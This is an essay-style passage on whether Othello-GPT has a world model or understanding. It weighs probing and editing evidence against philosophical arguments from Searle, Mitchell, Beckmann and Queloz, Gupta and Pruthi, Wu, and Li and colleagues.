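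Ng also responds to John Searle's Chinese Room argument. In Searle's 1980 thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols and appears to outsiders to understand Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer likewise only appears to understand. Ng prefers the Systems Reply, which holds that the person, the rulebook and the paper together understand Chinese even if no part does. He adds that no single neuron in his brain understands machine learning, but he hopes that all of them together do. The reply removes one reason for denying that a network of simple parts could understand, but gives no reason to think that Othello-GPT does.

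### Keeping track of a changing world

The most detailed philosophical case for understanding comes from Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They take understanding to be a grasp of how things are connected, and they distinguish three kinds:

- Conceptual understanding unites different descriptions of one thing. A language model may have a single internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responds to text in many languages and to pictures.
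- State-of-the-world understanding connects such features into facts. It is static when the facts stay fixed after training, as with "Marie Curie was a physicist", and dynamic when the model updates them as the world changes.
- Principled understanding replaces many memorised facts with a compact circuit that captures the rule behind them.

Othello-GPT has been cited as an example of dynamic state-of-the-world understanding. The network represents the state of the board's 64 squares and updates that representation with every move, although its weights no longer change after training.

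They answer a sceptic who compares the network to a climate model. Such a model may have no variable for jet streams, the bands of fast wind high in the atmosphere. An informed observer could still find jet streams in its output, but nobody would say the model understands them. The sceptic suggests that the Othello board may be in the network only in this sense.

Beckmann and Queloz give three replies. Their argument from linearity is that the network could have encoded the board in a form that no linear probe can read, yet it uses a simple format that matches the game as a player sees it. Their argument from isomorphism is that the network's directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, whereas an ordinary program might store one square at memory address 1000 and its neighbour at address 5000. When they plotted the directions of linear probes in two dimensions, rows and columns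 of the board formed rough lines. They acknowledge that part of this pattern may come from the probing method and that they did not test whether the network uses the pattern. Their argument from causal efficacy is based on the board edits.

The first and third replies may not separate Othello-GPT from a climate model as well as intended. A climate model stores wind speeds, so a weighted sum of its variables could probably detect a jet stream, and changing those winds would change the forecast. Someone who still denies that the climate model understands jet streams must have another reason, possibly that its equations update each patch of air from its neighbours and never treat a jet stream as a unit. Othello-GPT does treat squares as units, and some of its later neurons combine the contents of several squares to recognise a legal move. These neurons seem a better answer to the sceptic than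 the board's format or layout.

Beckmann and Queloz also claim that the network grasps the board as a connected system. They cite the championship model's saliency maps, which show distant squares affecting a predicted move. But imprecise edits may explain part of that pattern, and the synthetic model, whose board representation is better, shows little of it.

Some researchers limit what they conclude from Othello-GPT by comparing it to the fruit fly in biology, a simple system whose lessons may not extend to an open-ended and noisy world. They also note that late in the game the network may rely on shortcuts instead of its internal representation of the board, and infer that a model able to track the world will not always do so.

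*Agentic Large Language Models*, a text from October 2026, still presents Othello-GPT as the best-known case for world models. It treats the linear probes as having resolved the worry that the original probes, rather than the model, computed the board state. It also concludes that a model's variables need not be the ones people expect.

### Epicycles or an orrery

*LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (Mitchell, 2025) makes the best-known case for doubt, though Mitchell accepts most of the experimental findings. The original study's nonlinear probes did not convince her, because they might have computed the board themselves, but the linear probes impressed her. She and some collaborators tried to disprove the result and failed, and she grants that the network's board representation is causal and relevant to its task.

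Her definition of a world model also requires the model to be abstract, or compressed, and easy for its owner to use. She explains the difference with a scale proposed by Jacob Andreas of MIT. It ranks models by the questions they can answer. A look-up table answers only the questions stored in it. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun, but not where the planets will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show that too. Only a simulator can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier.

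She was persuaded that Othello-GPT falls short by the finding that it seems to build its board from many local rules. If the finding is right, she writes, the network is more like Ptolemy's astronomy, which added epicycles (circles upon circles) to predict the planets, than like an orrery. The rules give mostly accurate answers, but they are specific to one version of Othello and would not adapt to a 10×10 board. She also notes that the report on these rules had not been peer-reviewed.

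On Andreas's scale, however, Othello-GPT looks much like an orrery. It computes the position that results from any legal list of moves, and if a disc's colour is changed in its internal representation of the board, it predicts which moves would be legal in the altered position. It cannot predict which moves would be legal if diagonal captures did not count, because its input has no way to express that change of rule. The scale classifies models by the questions they can answer, whereas Mitchell's comparison with epicycles is about how the network reaches its answers. An orrery is also hard to adapt, since adding a ninth planet to one with eight requires new gears.

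The 10×10 board is a good challenge but a poor test of the existing network, which has no tokens for the 36 extra squares. Even a short, correct program would fail if it fixed the board's width at eight, though changing one number would repair it. A fairer test, which nobody seems to have tried, would add the missing tokens, train the network on 10×10 games, and compare how many games it needs with how many an untrained network needs. If the network had learned something general about flanking, it should need far fewer.

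Quanta Magazine puts the case against a coherent model more strongly, using the parable of the blind men and the elephant. In its version, researchers look for the whole elephant, a coherent Othello board inside the network, and find bits of snake, tree and rope. The comparison fits how the network seems to compute the board, but not the resulting representation, since a linear probe reads all 64 squares from one vector with over 99% accuracy. In the synthetic model, scattered rules apparently produce a coherent board.

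Mitchell suspects that people form abstract models because limited memory, speed and energy prevent them from learning huge numbers of special rules, and because their surroundings keep changing. Networks with many parameters face less of this pressure, so she suggests that researchers may need to constrain them in similar ways. Researchers could test that idea with Othello games whose rules keep changing.

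### Granting the board, questioning the understanding

Other critics accept for the sake of argument that a network has a world model, and ask what follows. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *Beyond World Models*, argue that even a perfect record of states and transitions can miss what a person would call understanding. (They cite the original Othello study as showing that the board can be decoded linearly, which was the later finding.)

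Their main example is a thought experiment by Douglas Hofstadter, in which a network of falling dominoes tests whether a number is prime. An operator sets up 641 dominoes at the input and tips the first one. One domino, on the path that signals a divisor, never falls. A world model of the dominoes supports only the explanation that none of that domino's neighbours fell, and that none of their neighbours did either. The better explanation is that 641 is prime, which is not a fact found in any list of fallen dominoes.

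A disc in a corner of an Othello board can never be captured, because a corner has no square beyond it on any line and so the disc can't be enclosed. If a disc on A1 has kept its colour for 40 moves, a record of the game can only show that the disc was never captured during those moves. A network could track the disc's colour perfectly without representing the reason it can't change.

Gupta and Pruthi make the same point about mathematics and physics. Following Henri Poincaré, they distinguish checking each step of a proof from seeing why the steps come in that order. Following Karl Popper, they argue that understanding Niels Bohr's theory requires knowing the problem it solved, which was why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies. They say that being able to picture electrons jumping between Bohr's fixed orbits is not enough.

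A defender of the view that understanding consists in having a world model could add the missing ideas to the model, for instance by including "641 is prime" among its states. Gupta and Pruthi reply that this makes the theory irrefutable, because any failure of understanding could then be fixed by adding another state. Their objection seems right about the general view, but it is not a problem for claims about a particular network. Researchers can use probes and edits to find out whether Othello-GPT has a direction for "this disc can never flip" and whether its predictions depend on it. Gupta and Pruthi stress that they are criticising a way of describing understanding and do not claim that AI models cannot understand.

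Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, asks whether a system that can use a representation can also acquire a new one. Two hypothetical systems have the same map of six places and the same method for finding routes, and both answer every question about the map correctly. They then receive reports on whether a path connects each of the 15 possible pairs of places in a different environment. One system draws a new map from the reports, while the other keeps its old map. No set of questions about the first map could have revealed this difference.

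According to the argument, Othello-GPT has a representation of the board that it uses to predict moves. Training on millions of games produced that representation, but training acts on the network from outside, and the finished network may be unable to work out the rules of a new game from examples. Wu does not accuse Ng of claiming otherwise. The concern is that looser descriptions, such as one that likens the result to "smart kids learning", may lead readers to credit the network with untested abilities. Fine-tuning experiments do not test the finished network alone, because they train it further.

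Wu's framework also suggests why it matters whether the network uses a compact procedure. If we know that a system finds routes by a correct search algorithm, we can trust it on maps and questions that nobody has tried. If it relies on a collection of approximate rules, we should trust it only on cases like those where the rules have worked. For Othello-GPT, those cases include many boards that no game can reach, but the edited boards usually differed from real ones by a single disc.

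### Which disagreements are about words

Li and colleagues wrote their 2025 definition of a world model partly because they had seen heated arguments in which it was unclear what the two sides disagreed about. The basic condition is an equation. Let $w$ be an Othello game so far, $\alpha$ the act of writing down its moves, $f_1$ the network up to some layer, and $g$ the probe. Let $\varphi_1$ be the function that gives the contents of the squares. The network contains a model of the board if

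$$\varphi_1(w) = g\left(f_1(\alpha(w))\right),$$

at least to a good approximation. In words, reading the network gives the same result as looking at the board. Both $g$ and $\varphi_1$ have to be simple, since otherwise almost any network would satisfy the equation for some $g$.

The definition puts no such limit on $f_1$. A network has a world model if the probe is simple and accurate, whether the network computes the board with a short algorithm or with thousands of overlapping rules. Mitchell's definition would exclude a network that uses the overlapping rules. She and Li could therefore agree about every neuron in Othello-GPT and still disagree about whether it has a world model. No experiment can settle that disagreement, because it is about how to use the term.

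Vafa and colleagues also differ from Li and colleagues in judging a model by the sequences it accepts, not by its activations. A program with a table of every possible game of noughts and crosses could pass such a test perfectly, but Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to say that this program has a model of the game. Conversely, the championship Othello model scores zero on the compression test, although a nonlinear probe recovers about 90% of the board from its activations.

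The table compares what different people ask of a world model, or of a network that makes good use of one.

| Requirement | Who proposes it | Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| A simple probe can read the state, and no equally simple function can find it in the input | Li and colleagues | Yes, for the synthetic model |
| Changing the state changes the output to match | Li and colleagues, Mitchell, Beckmann and Queloz | Yes |
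| The state determines the whole output | Li and colleagues, as a stricter condition | Not shown |
| The model is compressed and easy to adapt | Mitchell | Doubtful, and adaptation to a larger board is untested |
| Move lists that lead to the same board allow the same continuations | Vafa and colleagues | Nearly always for the synthetic model, not for the championship model |
| The network uses the state as a basis for new tasks | Vafa, Chang and colleagues | Mixed |

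Which requirements belong in the definition depends mostly on what the definition is for. Someone who wants to steer a network will care most about whether edits work, while someone who wants to predict its behavior in unfamiliar situations has more reason to require compactness. Whether Othello-GPT meets a given requirement is a question of fact, and most of what is still unknown concerns the requirements in the last three rows.

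The definition requires only that a network represent the current state. It leaves simulation, the ability to try out possible moves internally, for later work, so it cannot settle arguments with people who, like Mitchell, regard simulation as central to human understanding. Li and colleagues advise against asking whether a network "understands" its input at all, which they call a recipe for misunderstandings.

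### One closed game and ordinary text

A single counterexample would refute the claim that predicting sequences can never produce more than surface statistics, and Othello-GPT seems to be one, provided that lists of moves count as sequences of the relevant kind. The weaker claim that current language models rely mainly on surface statistics could still be true, because Othello-GPT does not show how often training on text leads a network to build a world model.

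Othello may be an unusually favourable case. The training set contained about 1.2 billion moves (20 million games of roughly 60 moves each), all following rules that fit on a page. The same number of words of ordinary text would cover a wide range of subjects, many of them only briefly. Random play also removes most shortcuts, since moves are not chosen for their popularity or strength. Ordinary text has many regularities that improve prediction without any model of the events described. In this respect it is more like the championship games, from which the same architecture learned a much less accurate representation of the board.

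In The Gradient, Li points to another difference. The board and whose turn it is together form a sufficient statistic for the next move: they contain everything in the move list that helps predict it. Researchers therefore knew in advance what a complete world model would have to contain. For ordinary text, they know at best a small part of this, so a probe may fail only because they chose the wrong labels.

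Li and colleagues speculate that general language models have at most local world models, which work only for certain kinds of input, rather than one that covers everything they can discuss. In support of this idea, an earlier study found that a language model given simple English stories in a restricted setting represented the changing state of the objects in them, but there was no evidence that this representation mattered for other text. If Li and colleagues are right, the question that divided researchers in the 2022 survey has no single answer. A model could track the state of a story well but do arithmetic by loosely related rules, as some studies that Mitchell cites suggest.

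### Discs that nobody placed

The claim about meaning raises a different problem, because Othello-GPT has never had contact with a board. For the synthetic model, no physical board ever existed, since a program generated the training games and the discs were only values in that program's memory.

Suppose someone built a panel of 64 lamps that glow red or green and change colour according to the rules of Othello. A log of its moves would look the same as a log of games played with discs, and a network trained on it would have the same weights. So nothing inside Othello-GPT could make its activations refer to discs rather than lamps. If meaning requires a link to particular things outside the sequence, the network could not have learned its tokens' meaning from the games.

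Some theories of representation are less demanding. Beckmann and Queloz draw on the view that a feature represents something if it plays a causal role in producing the relevant behaviour and the system uses it in a way that explains the system's success. The direction for "C3 is mine" qualifies, since later layers use it to find legal moves. They also cite an argument by Mollo and Millière that training gives internal states a function, much as natural selection gives the heart a function. A state with a function can be wrong, so by this standard the neuron for A4 makes an error when it pushes C4 towards "theirs" although the disc is "mine". Later layers correct this error.

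These theories can explain how the network represents squares and their owners, but they still do not distinguish discs from lamps. The distinction hardly matters for Othello, because the rules define the game regardless of material, so two people who play on the lamps are playing Othello. Most words are different. For example, two substances could fit the same patterns in every text ever written and still not both be water. Someone who thinks that this difference is part of what "water" means will not accept Othello-GPT as a counterexample, however accurately it represents the board.
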